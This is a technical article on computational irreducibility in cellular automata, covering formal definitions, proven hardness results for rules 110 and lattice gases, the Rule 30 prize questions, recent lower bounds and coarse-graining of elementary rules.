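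The 2011 version required the helper to take much less time than an average step of the efficient enumerating machine. For rule 30, an average step takes time proportional to n, and just writing a single row takes that long. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, noted that no helper could meet this limit, and instead allowed the helper up to a fixed multiple of the time that the fastest program for f takes for an average step.

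A function is computationally irreducible if every machine that computes f(n) for all n does so through an approximation of this kind. In 2013 Zwirn distinguished two grades of irreducibility. A function is strongly irreducible if the condition holds for every n, and irreducible if it holds for infinitely many n. He needed the weaker grade for functions such as one that equals 1 at every even number, and so is trivial to compute there, but takes the values of a strongly irreducible function at the odd numbers.

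Zwirn and Delahaye then prove that no machine computes an irreducible function faster than an efficient enumerating machine, apart from a constant factor. Suppose M computes an irreducible function. By the definition, M writes the intermediate results r1 to rn along the way. We can alter M so that it pauses at each one while the helper writes the corresponding value of f. The altered machine writes f(1) to f(n) in order, so it is an enumerating machine and cannot be faster than the efficient one. The pauses add at most a fixed multiple of M's own running time, so M cannot be faster than the efficient machine by more than a constant factor.

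The theorem applies only to functions that satisfy the definition. To show that a function does, one must prove something about every program that computes it, including programs nobody has thought of. The 2011 paper's candidates include rule 30, rule 110 and 2^n written in decimal. But 2^n is not irreducible, because repeated squaring computes it faster than the theorem allows for an irreducible function. The powers from 2^1 to 2^n have about 0.15n² digits, all of which an enumerating machine has to write, while repeated squaring with a fast method of multiplication needs time that grows only slightly faster than n. Zwirn made a similar observation in 2013 about 3^n, which a program can compute from only some of the earlier powers.

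In 2023 Zwirn acknowledged that nobody has rigorously shown that rule 110 or Langton's ant satisfies the definition, and that it is an open problem whether any function does. Langton's ant is an automaton in which an "ant" walks over a grid, turning right on black squares and left on white ones, and changing the colour of each square as it leaves. On an empty grid it wanders apparently at random for about 10,000 steps, then builds a straight path by repeating the same 104 moves forever. The ant is reducible from that starting state, because once it begins the path we can calculate its position at any later step from the 104-move cycle. It can therefore only be irreducible as a function of its starting pattern.

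The requirement about the path may also be too strict. A program can compute rule 30 diagonal by diagonal from the left edge, because each cell depends only on cells in its own diagonal and the two before it. The program does the same updates in a different order and takes about as long. It can discard each diagonal once it has computed the next two, keeping only the cell that belongs to row n, so it never holds a complete earlier row. If there is no quick way to rebuild the earlier rows from the diagonals, this program is not an approximation, and rule 30 would fail the definition even if no program could compute it faster.

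### Formulas, growth rates and short descriptions

The useful question about a formula for a system's state at step n is how much work it takes to evaluate. People often explain irreducibility by saying that no such formula exists, but Zwirn objects that this means nothing until we say which operations a formula may use. Wolfram, in *Formulas [and computational irreducibility]*, notes that we can always construct some formula for a cellular automaton. For rule 30, we can substitute the rule into itself, so that a cell's colour is given by a formula with three cells after one step, nine after two, and 59,049 after ten. Evaluating it takes longer than running the automaton. Sundman's series for the three-body problem has the same defect.

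We could also drop the requirement about the path and call a function irreducible if no program's running time grows more slowly than that of an enumerating machine. This is closer to what computer scientists know how to study. But rule 2, which only moves one black cell to the left, would then count as irreducible, because writing row n directly takes about as long as running the rule. Zwirn and Delahaye exclude such cases by considering only automata that take about n² steps to run. Some functions also have no best possible growth rate. The computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that, for some problems, a much faster program exists for every program that solves them. Blum's examples are artificial, and Zwirn assumes that the functions he himself considers are not like them.

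The saving needed to count as a shortcut is a matter of choice. Wolfram does not doubt that regularities in rule 30 could give the colour of its nth centre cell in fewer than n² updates. In his 2019 prize question, he therefore asks whether anyone can find the colour with less work than n, a threshold he calls somewhat arbitrary.

Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, doubt that ordinary complexity theory fits computational irreducibility, because the theory compares inputs of different lengths and rule 30 starting from one black cell has a single fixed input. Zwirn and Delahaye avoid this problem by treating n itself as the input. Zenil and colleagues also ask whether "irreducible" means that no shortcut exists or only that nobody knows one, and think Wolfram's original statement allows the second interpretation.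 On that interpretation, rule 30 is irreducible now but would stop being so if someone found a shortcut, whereas on Zwirn and Delahaye's definition its status doesn't depend on what anyone discovers.

Another possible measure is how briefly we can describe the result. The algorithmic complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. For a million coin tosses, that length is almost certainly about a million binary digits. Row n of rule 30 looks equally random, but a short program prints it, because the program needs only the eight entries of the rule, the number n and an instruction to repeat. For n = 1,000,000, n takes only 20 binary digits.

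A short description can still take a long time to carry out. The physicist Charles Bennett's logical depth measures this time as, roughly, how long the shortest program for a string takes to run. The coin tosses are shallow because their shortest program prints them directly, and a million zeros are shallow because a short loop produces them. A deep string has a short program that takes a long time to produce it.

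An extreme example is the string that records, for each of the first million Turing machines in some numbering, a 1 if the machine eventually halts and a 0 if it runs forever. The number of 1s, which takes at most 20 binary digits to write, is enough to determine the whole string. A program given that number can run all the machines in parallel until that many have halted, and the rest never will. But it has to wait for the slowest machine that halts, and as the list of machines grows, that wait grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

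If rule 30 has no shortcut, its rows are deep too, though far less so, because the short program that prints row n needs about n² updates to produce 2n + 1 cells. If someone finds a shortcut that is also short to write down, the rows will turn out to be shallow. Either way, the rule and the number n completely describe the row, so a short description does not imply that the row can be predicted quickly. It does not imply slow prediction either, because rule 90 has an equally short description and its rows can be predicted quickly.

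Zwirn and Delahaye considered defining irreducibility as depth that grows at least as fast as n². They rejected this because of functions whose only values are 0 and 1, such as the colour of rule 30's nth centre cell. Each value is shallow because a short program can print it directly. The difficulty in predicting rule 30 is finding one fast program that is right for every n, but depth allows a different program for each n.

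## What has been proved about shortcuts

Some computations provably have no substantial shortcut, and for several automata, a fast way to predict them would also solve thousands of unrelated problems quickly. But nobody has proved that rule 30 lacks a shortcut, or that any function satisfies Zwirn and Delahaye's definition of irreducibility.

### The time hierarchy theorem

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which implies that some problems need a long computation whatever program we use. For example, some yes-or-no problems can be solved in about n³ steps, where n is the length of the input, but no program can solve them in n² steps.

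The proof constructs such a question. A program's text can be the input to another program or to the program itself. Let D be a program whose input is the text of some program P followed by any number of zeros, n symbols in all. D imitates P running on this same input and stops after n³ steps. D answers no if P has answered yes by then, and yes otherwise.

Suppose a faster program, Q, always gave the same answers as D in n² steps. We can give D the text of Q followed by a string of zeros. D takes longer to imitate Q than Q takes to run, but only by a factor that grows about as fast as the logarithm of n. With enough zeros, D finishes the imitation within its n³ steps and gives the opposite of Q's answer. So Q gets this input wrong, and the same argument applies to every other program that takes n² steps.

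D is designed only to give different answers from faster programs, and its answers have no other use. The theorem matters for cellular automata because some of them can run D.

### How rule 110 runs a program

In rule 110, a white cell turns black if its right neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. Cook's *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (2009) gives a procedure that converts any Turing machine and its tape contents into a starting row for this rule, by way of two simpler systems.

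A tag system repeatedly changes a string of letters. At each step it adds a string to the end, chosen according to the first letter, and removes a fixed number of letters from the front. Cook mentions one by Liesbeth De Mol that removes two letters at a time. If the first letter is A it adds BC, if it is B it adds A, and if it is C it adds AAA. Starting from three As, it produces:

```
AAA
ABC
CBC
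CAAA
AAAAA
```

The system turns 3 into 5. In general, it replaces an even number x with x/2 and an odd number x with (3x + 1)/2, although each step depends on only one letter.

A cyclic tag system works on a word made of the letters Y and N, and cycles through a fixed list of strings. Each step removes the word's first letter, adds the current string to the word's end if that letter was Y, and moves to the next string on the list. To imitate De Mol's system, we can write A as YNN, B as NYN and C as NNY, and start the list with the coded strings that A, B and C add. The Y in each letter's code is then removed when the list reaches that letter's string. Three empty strings complete the list, so the second of the two letters that De Mol's system removes at each step adds nothing.

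On a suitable repeating background, rule 110 produces gliders, small patterns that travel sideways at a steady speed and keep their shape until they collide. Cook writes the string of Ys and Ns as clusters of gliders in the middle of the starting row, and the list as clusters that repeat endlessly to the right. Another repeating pattern fills the row to the left. Collisions between these clusters remove and add Ys and Ns. If the original Turing machine halts, a collision produces the sequence of cells 01101001101000, which otherwise never appears.

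### Questions about an unlimited future

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Suppose a program H could do this. We could then write a program that takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P halts when given its own text. Our program then runs forever if P halts, and halts if P runs forever. Given its own text, it would halt if and only if it did not halt, so H cannot exist. The proof uses the same argument as the time hierarchy theorem, but without a time limit.

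Cook's conversion extends this result to rule 110. If a program could tell, for every starting row of his type, whether 01101001101000 will ever appear, it would solve the halting problem. So the question is undecidable, even though the rule and the starting row completely determine the answer.

Any question about a given finite number of steps remains decidable, because we can run the rule for that many steps. The colour of one cell after t steps depends on a triangle of earlier cells, which takes t² updates to fill in, whatever the starting row. The undecidable question is whether a pattern ever appears. If it does, we will see it by running the rule for long enough, but a pattern that has not appeared after a trillion steps may still appear later. For many particular starting rows we can prove that it never will. Turing's result rules out only a single method that answers the question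 for every starting row.

### How quickly rule 110 computes

Cook's original construction was extremely slow. It relied on a 1960s method that has to write the tape's contents in tally marks, because a tag system cannot easily keep track of which letters are next to each other. A tape of 20 binary digits can need about a million marks, and each further digit doubles the number. An exponentially faster way of predicting rule 110 might therefore only have made up for this slowdown.

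*The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) describes how Neary and Woods made tag systems more efficient at imitating Turing machines. Their tag system keeps track of the order of the letters, so it can imitate t steps of a Turing machine in about t⁴ log² t steps. Rule 110 also needs only polynomially many steps to imitate a Turing machine.

Combined with the time hierarchy theorem, this rules out a large class of shortcuts. The theorem provides a problem that can be solved in about 2^n steps but not in 2^(n/2). We can build a Turing machine that halts when the answer is yes and runs forever when it is no, and convert it into a starting row. If the answer is yes, Cook's pattern appears within some fixed power of 2^n steps, which we take as t. A program that could tell very quickly whether the pattern appears within t steps would therefore solve the original problem faster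 than the theorem allows. So any program that answers this question correctly for every starting row must sometimes take at least t^c steps, for some constant c > 0. Comparing the binary digits of t, as we did for rule 90, therefore cannot answer it for every starting row.

The argument needs no unproved assumption, but the exponent of t may be much smaller than one, so it does not exclude a program that takes, say, the square root of t steps.

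### Circuits and parallel computers

Some long computations become short if many processors share the work. Adding 1,048,576 numbers one after another takes about a million steps. With enough processors, we can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds. A problem of size n is in the class NC if it has this kind of speed-up, meaning that polynomially many processors in n can solve it in a number of rounds bounded by a fixed power of log n. P is the class of problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time.

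Evaluating a logic circuit, which means finding its output from its inputs, seems to resist such a speed-up. The circuit's AND, OR and NOT gates are arranged in levels. Many processors can handle all the gates of one level at once, but they need those results before they can start on the next level. A circuit with a thousand levels therefore seems to need about a thousand rounds.

Any polynomial-time computation can be written as a circuit. Each symbol on a Turing machine's tape depends only on what was in that cell and its two neighbors one step earlier, so a small group of gates can compute it, and one layer of such groups can carry out one step of the machine. If there were a fast parallel method for evaluating circuits, every problem in P would have one, and P would equal NC. Problems with this property are called P-complete.

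An automaton can be proved P-complete by building a circuit's wires and gates into its starting state, so that predicting the colour of one cell gives the circuit's output. Neary and Woods proved rule 110 P-complete by showing that it can simulate Turing machines efficiently. One processor per cell can run rule 110 for t steps in t rounds. Unless P equals NC, no parallel method can reduce this to a fixed power of log t.

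### Gases, votes and magnets

Predicting some simplified models of physical systems is also P-complete. In a lattice gas, particles move along the lines of a grid and collide where they meet. Moore and Nordahl study two lattice gases in *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete*. In the simpler one, which uses a square grid, only head-on collisions have any effect, and they turn both particles at right angles to their old paths.

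Moore and Nordahl use a particle moving upwards to mean "true" and a missing particle to mean "false". In their AND gate, each input particle hits a particle moving down, and the collision sends particles sideways. If both inputs are present, two of these sideways particles meet head-on, and one of the resulting particles leaves upwards as the output. In the NOT gate, two particles collide and trigger the release of an upward particle, unless an input particle hits one of them first.

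A smaller speed-up, such as predicting t steps in t^0.9 rounds, would still be useful. Moore and Nordahl limit this too, using a theorem by Anne Condon about circuits with as many levels as gates per level. If some problem in P lacks even this kind of parallel speed-up, evaluating such a circuit takes a number of rounds roughly proportional to its number of levels. A circuit of this shape with n gates has √n levels, and the gas takes about n steps to evaluate it. So, under the same assumption, no method can predict t steps of the gas in t^α rounds if α is less than 1/2. For a million steps, that means roughly a thousand rounds, ignoring constant factors. Moore and Nordahl conjecture that the prediction actually takes about t rounds, in which case no method is much faster than running the gas.

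These bounds apply to predicting individual particles, but someone simulating a fluid usually wants averages. Moore and Nordahl point out that averages can be much easier to predict. Their example is a universal automaton made of colliding billiard balls. Its large-scale behaviour follows the heat equation, which is easy to solve.

Moore's *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* studies a three-dimensional grid in which each cell takes the majority colour among itself and its six neighbours. A trough of black cells acts as a wire. Each white cell along the bottom has three black neighbours, one short of the four it needs to turn black. If one of these white cells turns black, the next has four black neighbours and turns black too, so a signal runs along the trough. The central cell of an AND gate starts with two black neighbours and needs two signals to turn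 black, while that of an OR gate starts with three and needs one. The automaton needs no NOT gate, because we can rewrite any circuit so that NOT applies only to the inputs.

Moore extends the result to the Ising model, a simplified magnet whose atoms point up or down. At zero temperature, atoms chosen at random turn to match the majority of their neighbours, with ties broken at random. In three or more dimensions, determining whether a particular atom could be pointing up after a given number of steps is P-complete.

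In one dimension both problems are easy. The two-dimensional case is harder to settle because wires on a flat grid cannot simply cross, and circuits of AND and OR gates without crossings can be evaluated quickly in parallel. In *Complexity of the Freezing Majority Rule with L-shaped Neighborhoods*, Concha-Vega, Goles and colleagues (2025) describe the ordinary two-dimensional case as unresolved. They study a variant in which black cells stay black and a white cell's next color depends only on cells to its north and east. If the rule reaches one cell in each direction, on a grid whose edges wrap around, a white cell stays white forever exactly when a chain of white cells leads from it into a closed loop. A parallel computer can check this quickly. If the rule reaches two cells in each direction, prediction becomes P-complete.

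Other automata are provably easy to predict. Moore cites a class of "quasi-linear" automata, whose update rules obey certain algebraic identities. A parallel computer can predict their state after t steps in about log t or log² t rounds. In rule 90, for example, a cell's colour after a million steps depends only on whether an odd number of 128 particular starting cells were black. A parallel computer can work this out for any starting row in seven rounds by combining the cells in pairs.

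### Conditions on the hardness results

The P-completeness results rule out fast parallel prediction only if P differs from NC. Most computer scientists think it does, but nobody has proved it, and some similar beliefs have turned out to be false. For example, many researchers assumed that a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas takes exponential time to solve (the exponential time hypothesis). Vitalik (2026) mentions in *What AI math is like* that AI disproved this hypothesis in 2026.

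The theorems also concern the hardest starting states. A gas that computes the output of a circuit needs every particle in exactly the right place, which would almost never happen by chance. A program that predicted the gas quickly from most starting states, but failed on those that encode circuits, would not contradict any of the theorems.

A rule can also be easy to predict from one simple starting row even when the algebra behind rule 90's shortcut does not apply to it in general. In rule 22, a cell turns black when exactly one of the three cells it depends on, p, q and r, is black. This is the same as p + q + r + pqr being odd, and because of the product pqr, the effects of black cells do not simply add up. But Chan-López and Martín-Ruiz (2026), in *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30*, proved that if rule 22 starts from a single black cell, the black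 cells in every even-numbered row are at least four places apart. Three neighbouring cells in those rows therefore never contain more than one black cell, so the product is always zero, and an exact formula gives the whole row. Row 1,000,000 has 128 black cells, and the next row has 384.

Rule 30 has a product in its formula too, but its black cells do not stay far apart.

### The Rule 30 prize questions

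On 1 October 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 for the answers to three questions about the centre column that rule 30 produces from a single black cell. They are worth $10,000 each, according to Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram announces 30000 in prizes in Rule 30 contest*:

1. Does the column never settle into a repeating cycle?
2. Do black and white occur equally often on average?
3. Does finding the nth cell take at least about n steps of work?

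All three are still open, though researchers published partial results in 2026.

On the first question, Erica Jen had already proved that at most one column can become periodic when rule 30 starts from finitely many black cells. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that no column ever settles on a single colour if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of black cells. In rule 30, a new cell is left XOR (centre OR right), so if a column stays white, the cells on its two sides must always match. Condrey uses this to work out the starting cells on the left, one at a time, from those on the right. The cells on the left eventually alternate between black and white forever, so the starting row would need infinitely many black cells.

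Suppose a column stays black. Then "centre OR right" is always 1, so the new cell can be black only if the left cell is white. The column to the left would have to stay white, which is impossible.

Condrey also shows that if all the black cells of the starting row lie within w places of a column, that column can keep its starting colour for at most w + 2 rows. A repeating cycle of two or more cells remains possible, so the first question is still open.

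Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, studied diagonals, which do repeat. For example, the cells seven places in from the right edge repeat every 32 rows. A million is a multiple of 32, so that cell is white in row 1,000,000, as it is in row 0. Nersissian proved that the period of the mth diagonal from the right edge is at least about m/2, so the periods grow without limit.

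This gives a shortcut along any one diagonal, but not down the centre column. The centre cell of row n lies on diagonal n + 1, so each new centre cell needs the formula for a new diagonal. Nersissian distinguishes the time needed to evaluate a formula from the time needed to find it. A short formula saves no time if finding it takes as long as running the rule.

A positive answer to the third question would not prove that rule 30 is computationally irreducible. It would exclude methods that find the centre cell of row n in far fewer than n steps, but running the rule to that row takes about n² updates. A method that found the centre cell of row 1,000,000 in a million steps would therefore still be a shortcut, taking about a millionth as many steps as running the rule.

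### Why it is hard to prove that no shortcut exists

A single example proves that a shortcut exists, but a proof that none exists has to cover every possible program. Failing to find a faster method is unreliable evidence that none exists, as the history of multiplication shows.

The school method of multiplication takes about n² steps for n-digit numbers, because we multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other. For 1234 times 5678, adding up the products for each decimal place gives 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and carrying gives 7,006,652. The Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of regular waves, gives a faster way to get those seven totals. We transform both lists of digits, multiply the results entry by entry and transform back. The fast Fourier transform, published in 1965, takes about n log n operations for a list of n numbers.

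In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that n-digit numbers could be multiplied in about n log n steps, and Harvey and van der Hoeven, in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, found a method that achieves this. Most experts thought n log n was the best possible. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that takes n(log n)^(1-ε) steps, for a small positive ε. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, contrasted this result with most of the other surprising results released with it, which had been expected to be true.

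The same release contained a slightly faster Fourier transform. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, says it takes about n(log n)^0.9999999999999 operations and does not expect anyone to use it. For a million numbers, the change in the exponent alone reduces the number of operations by about three parts in ten trillion. Vitalik says that most of the recent AI-discovered algorithms have such large constant factors that they are useless at any practical size. An algorithm can still disprove the claim that no faster one exists, even if it is useless in practice.

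Seven weeks later, OpenAI published a much bigger improvement to the Fourier transform and proved that it is close to the best possible. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) gives the number of operations as n√(log n), apart from arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm. For a million numbers, n log n is about 20 million and n√(log n) is about 4.5 million, ignoring constant factors.

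The lower bound holds for linear circuits, in which each step forms a weighted sum of two values already computed, with weights fixed in advance. An ordinary computer can also compare numbers, multiply two inputs or work on their digits, and the proof does not rule out a faster method that uses such operations.

Other recent lower bounds also apply only to programs limited to certain operations. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that no polynomial-size circuit whose gates only add and multiply can compute the permanent, a sum of products of entries in a square table of numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that this had been a central open problem since the late 1970s, as a warm-up for the more famous question about ordinary computers, whether P equals NP.

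Lower bounds for ordinary logic circuits are far weaker. For decades, the best ones for explicitly described problems in P were small multiples of the input length. In the same month, OpenAI proved a lower bound that grows faster than the input length for networks that check whether a list contains a repeated entry. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) extends this bound to ordinary logic circuits.

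The third prize question requires a much stronger result. The input is only the number n, which for row 1,000,000 is 20 binary digits long, and the task is to show that the computation takes at least about a million steps. The time hierarchy theorem gives exponential bounds of this kind, but only for problems whose inputs can contain the text of an arbitrary program. The rule 110 results also need space for a program, which the starting row provides. In the Rule 30 problem, the starting row is always one black cell, and nobody has found a way to encode other computations in the choice of n.

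## Coarse-graining a cellular automaton

Most of the hardness results above concern exact cells or particles, and Moore and Nordahl pointed out that averages can be much easier to predict. In *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether an automaton could have a shortcut for predicting a coarser description even if it has none for predicting its individual cells. They objected to Wolfram's suggestion that irreducibility explains why scientists find complex systems so hard to model. His explanation assumes that models must be infinitely precise, they argued, but physical models are usually accurate only down to some scale.

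*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) details an attempt to coarse-grain all 256 elementary automata. A coarse-graining counted only if it gave exactly the right answer for every starting row.

### Running first or projecting first

Divide a row into blocks of N neighbouring cells, and choose a projection P that assigns one colour to each possible block. P turns a row a into a shorter row, P(a), with one cell per block. The question is whether the shorter row obeys a rule of its own, which we can call g. There are two ways to get the later short row. We can run the original rule f for T steps and then project, or project first and run g for one step. The coarse-graining works if the two always agree:

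P(f^T(a)) = g(P(a)) for every starting row a

Here f^T means f applied T times. If the two sides agree for one step of g, they agree for any number of steps, so we can make the whole prediction on the short row.

Israeli and Goldenfeld set T equal to N. A cell can influence only its immediate neighbours in one step, so after N steps a block depends only on its own starting cells and those of the two blocks beside it. The new rule g therefore has the same form as f, with three cells determining the next colour of the middle one.

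The condition fails if two rows have the same projection now but different projections later, because g would have to give two outputs for the same input. The number of black cells in a row of rule 30 failed in this way. Two broader theories use similar conditions. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) states the requirement for many kinds of dynamical systems, and *Software in the natural world* (2024) calls a coarse-graining computationally closed if it yields a new automaton.

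Few projections satisfy the condition. There are 2^8 = 256 ways to colour the eight possible blocks of three cells black or white. Israeli and Goldenfeld excluded the two that give every block the same colour, because these satisfy the condition but keep no information about the cells. Each of the other 254 has to work for all 512 combinations of three neighbouring blocks.

### Rule 146 becomes rule 128

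Wolfram sorts automata into four classes by how they look. Class 1 automata settle into a steady state, class 2 produce repeating or nested patterns, class 3 look random, and class 4 produce localised structures that move and interact. Rule 146 is in class 3. It turns a cell black when the cell and its two neighbours are 111, 100 or 001 from left to right, where 1 means black.

We group the cells into blocks of three and call a block black only if all three of its cells are black. To find g, we need to know which patterns produce three adjacent black cells. Those three cells depend on five cells in the previous row, a, b, c, d and e, and are all black only if each of the triples abc, bcd and cde is 111, 100 or 001.

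- If abc is 100, then bcd begins with 00 and must be 001. But then cde begins with 01, and none of the three patterns does.
- If abc is 001, then bcd begins with 01, which is already impossible.
- If abc is 111, then bcd begins with 11 and must be 111, and the same goes for cde.

So 111 can come only from 11111. A solid black region therefore loses one cell on each side at every step, whatever surrounds it, and no new region of three or more black cells can form.

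Going back three steps, a black block needs nine black cells, which are exactly the block itself and the two beside it. A block is therefore black three steps later if it and both its neighbours are black now, and white otherwise. This is rule 128, which is in class 1. Here are three black blocks under rule 146, with the projected rows on the right:

```
step 0    000 111 111 111 000      0 1 1 1 0
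step 1    001 011 111 110 100
step 2    010 001 111 100 010
step 3    101 010 111 010 101      0 0 1 0 0
```

Running rule 128 once on the first projected row gives the second one directly.

Rule 128 can be predicted without simulating every step, because a stretch of black cells shrinks by two at each step. If 1,001 neighbouring blocks start out black, one will be left after 500 steps of rule 128, which correspond to 1,500 steps of rule 146. Rule 146 looks random, but its higher-level state can be predicted by subtraction.

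That higher level contains little information, though. A block is black after t steps only if 2t + 3 particular cells of the starting row were all black. In a random starting row, the probability of this is 1 in 2^(2t + 3), so after nine steps only about one block in two million is black. The short row soon turns white almost everywhere, while rule 146 goes on producing its irregular pattern. Predicting that a given block won't be solid black is then correct but says almost nothing about that pattern.

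Rule 184 has a more informative higher level. It is a simple model of a one-lane road, in which a black cell is a car that moves one place to the right if the cell ahead is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of two and coloured each block white, grey or black according to whether it held no cars, one or two. This gives a three-colour automaton in which white stretches are empty road, black stretches are traffic jams, and grey stretches are free-flowing traffic except near the edges of jams. For longer blocks, the number of cars is not quite enough to determine a block's colour. A block of ten has 11 possible numbers of cars, but the formula they fitted to their results gives 21 colours, which is far fewer than the 1,024 possible blocks.

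### Relevant and irrelevant detail

Israeli and Goldenfeld call a detail irrelevant if it makes no difference to the automaton's later cells. For example, rule 110 turns both 010110 and 011010 into five black cells followed by a copy of the cell to the block's right, whatever cells surround the block. Giving the two blocks one colour therefore loses nothing that affects the future. A coarse-graining that discards only irrelevant detail must still reproduce all the long-term behaviour of the original automaton, so it is just as complex.

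A projection can discard a relevant detail, meaning one that affects later cells, if its effects never show in the projected row. In a starting row of rule 146, Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced one three-cell block with another that also projects to white. The difference between the two runs spread without limit in a complicated pattern, but the projected rows were identical throughout. Rule 146 can be coarse-grained to the much simpler rule 128 only because the projection discards relevant detail.

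Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006) compare this with a chaotic system that ends up in one of two regions and then moves around inside it. Any small difference at the start changes the later path, so the starting points can't be merged by discarding irrelevant detail. But a description that records only which region the system is in may be perfectly predictable.

One automaton can have some coarse-grainings that discard relevant detail and others that discard only irrelevant detail. With blocks of six, rule 146 also has a 62-colour version that merges two pairs of the 64 possible blocks and discards only irrelevant detail. Francois points out in *About Coarse Graining by elimination of relevant degrees of freedom* that rule 146 stays in class 3 if we remove only irrelevant detail. Whether the rule becomes simple at a higher level therefore depends on whether we also discard relevant detail.

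Israeli and Goldenfeld treat a higher-level description as partly objective. The automaton determines which projections satisfy the condition, and the scientist chooses among them.

### What 240 out of 256 means

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including members of all four classes. Where one elementary rule coarse-grained to another, the result never looked more complex than the original. The 16 rules they could not coarse-grain were 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror-image and colour-swapped forms. Rule 154 is in class 2, so the failures were not limited to rules that look random. In 2004 they did not know whether they had failed for lack of computing power or for a deeper reason, and in 2006 they said they suspected a lack of computing power.

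The 16 rules can all produce every pattern of cells. Wolfram, in *Surjectivity and injectivity*, counts 30 elementary rules with this property. Under each of the other 226, some patterns can appear only in the starting row. *Orbits of Bernoulli Measures in Cellular Automata* (2020) lists the 30, apart from mirror images and colour swaps. Fourteen of them depend only on whether the sum of certain neighbouring cells is odd or even, as rules 90 and 150 do. The remaining 16 are exactly the rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain.

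The rules in both groups of successes are easy to coarse-grain. After two steps of rule 90, a cell's value is the sum, modulo 2, of the cells two places to its left and right, because its own starting value is added twice and cancels. Keeping every second cell of every second row gives rule 90 again. Rule 105 becomes rule 150 if we color a block of two cells black when the cells match. But we can already predict these rules cell by cell using algebra.

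For the 226 rules with impossible patterns, we can make the blocks long enough to contain such a pattern, pick a block that the rule can never produce, colour it black and colour all the others white. Black cells may appear in the first projected row, but every later row is white. The projected rows therefore follow rule 0, which turns every cell white, and the coarse-graining satisfies the condition exactly.

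The count of 240 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Some of those rules, such as rule 146, have much better coarse-grainings, but the count would be the same if none did.

This approach doesn't work for rule 30. Its new cell is left XOR (centre OR right), so to produce any block, we can choose the two rightmost old cells freely and then work out the others from right to left. Every block therefore has exactly four predecessors. Another projection might still work, since nobody has shown that they all fail.

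The search is hard because there are 2^(2^N) ways to colour blocks of N cells black or white, which is 65,536 for N = 4 and about 3.4 × 10^38 for N = 7. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried every colouring only up to N = 4, and used another method to look for coarse-grainings with more than two colours. In *A novel algorithm for coarse-graining of cellular automata*, Magiera and Dzwinel (2014) reduced the computation the search needs, and found that the share of elementary rules with a coarse-graining rises strongly with block length.

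Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, found a way to check every projection from one elementary rule to another up to N = 7 on a laptop. Their program colours the blocks one at a time and abandons a colouring as soon as it breaks the condition. Suppose it is testing projections from rule 196 to rule 192 with blocks of two, and has coloured 00 white and 01 black. Two steps of rule 196 leave the middle block of 00 01 00 unchanged, so it should stay black, but rule 192 turns a black cell white when both its neighbours are white. The program can therefore skip every colouring that starts this way.

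They found 56 new coarse-grainings with blocks of five and six cells, none with blocks of seven, and none for the 16 rules. They also point out that there is no method for proving that a rule has no coarse-graining at any block length.

### The test of rule 110

The main claim of the 2004 paper is that an irreducible process can be predictable, and even reducible, at a coarse-grained level. Rule 146 doesn't establish this, because nobody has proved that it is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld say that rule 110 is the only elementary rule proved irreducible. The proof they mean shows that rule 110 is universal, which rules out only very fast prediction methods that work from every starting row.

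They reduced rule 110 to rule 0 by using the pattern 01010, which rule 110 can never produce. Working backwards as we did for rule 146 shows that 010 can come only from 11100. Since 01010 contains 010 twice, two places apart, the row before it would need two copies of 11100 two places apart, but then the fourth cell would have to be white for the first copy and black for the second.

With blocks of five cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld made 01010 black and every other block white. The only prediction this gives is that 01010 will not appear in any later block, which is true for every starting row. A coarse-graining with blocks of 13 gives the same kind of prediction for a pattern that can appear in the first 12 steps but never again. They add "however trivial" when they call this higher level predictable.

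The coarse-grainings of rule 110 that keep more information discard only irrelevant detail, and not much of it:

| Block length | Possible blocks | Colours saved by merging | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 8 | 256 | 22 | 8.6% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 182 | 17.8% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 1,131 | 27.6% |

The share rises with block length, and Israeli and Goldenfeld expect this to continue. But at length 12, identifying one of the 2,965 remaining colours still takes about 11.5 bits, compared with 12 for the full block. The new automaton is also as complex as rule 110, so it is no easier to predict.

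After rule 110 has run for 21 steps, many blocks of 21 cells can no longer occur. A table for running the rule block by block can omit them, which shrinks it to about 3% of its full size. Wolfram calls this kind of constant saving superficial reducibility. The share of impossible blocks grows almost in proportion to block length, and Israeli and Goldenfeld suggest that "superficial" would be the wrong word if that share approached 100%.

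They found a better example in Albert and Culik's 14-colour universal automaton, which leaves some entries of its rule table open. If a cell keeps its colour in all the open cases, grouping the cells in twos gives a four-colour automaton in which nothing ever changes. Its cells mark three types of persistent structure in the original. This is a real prediction about a universal system, though it depends on that choice for the open entries.

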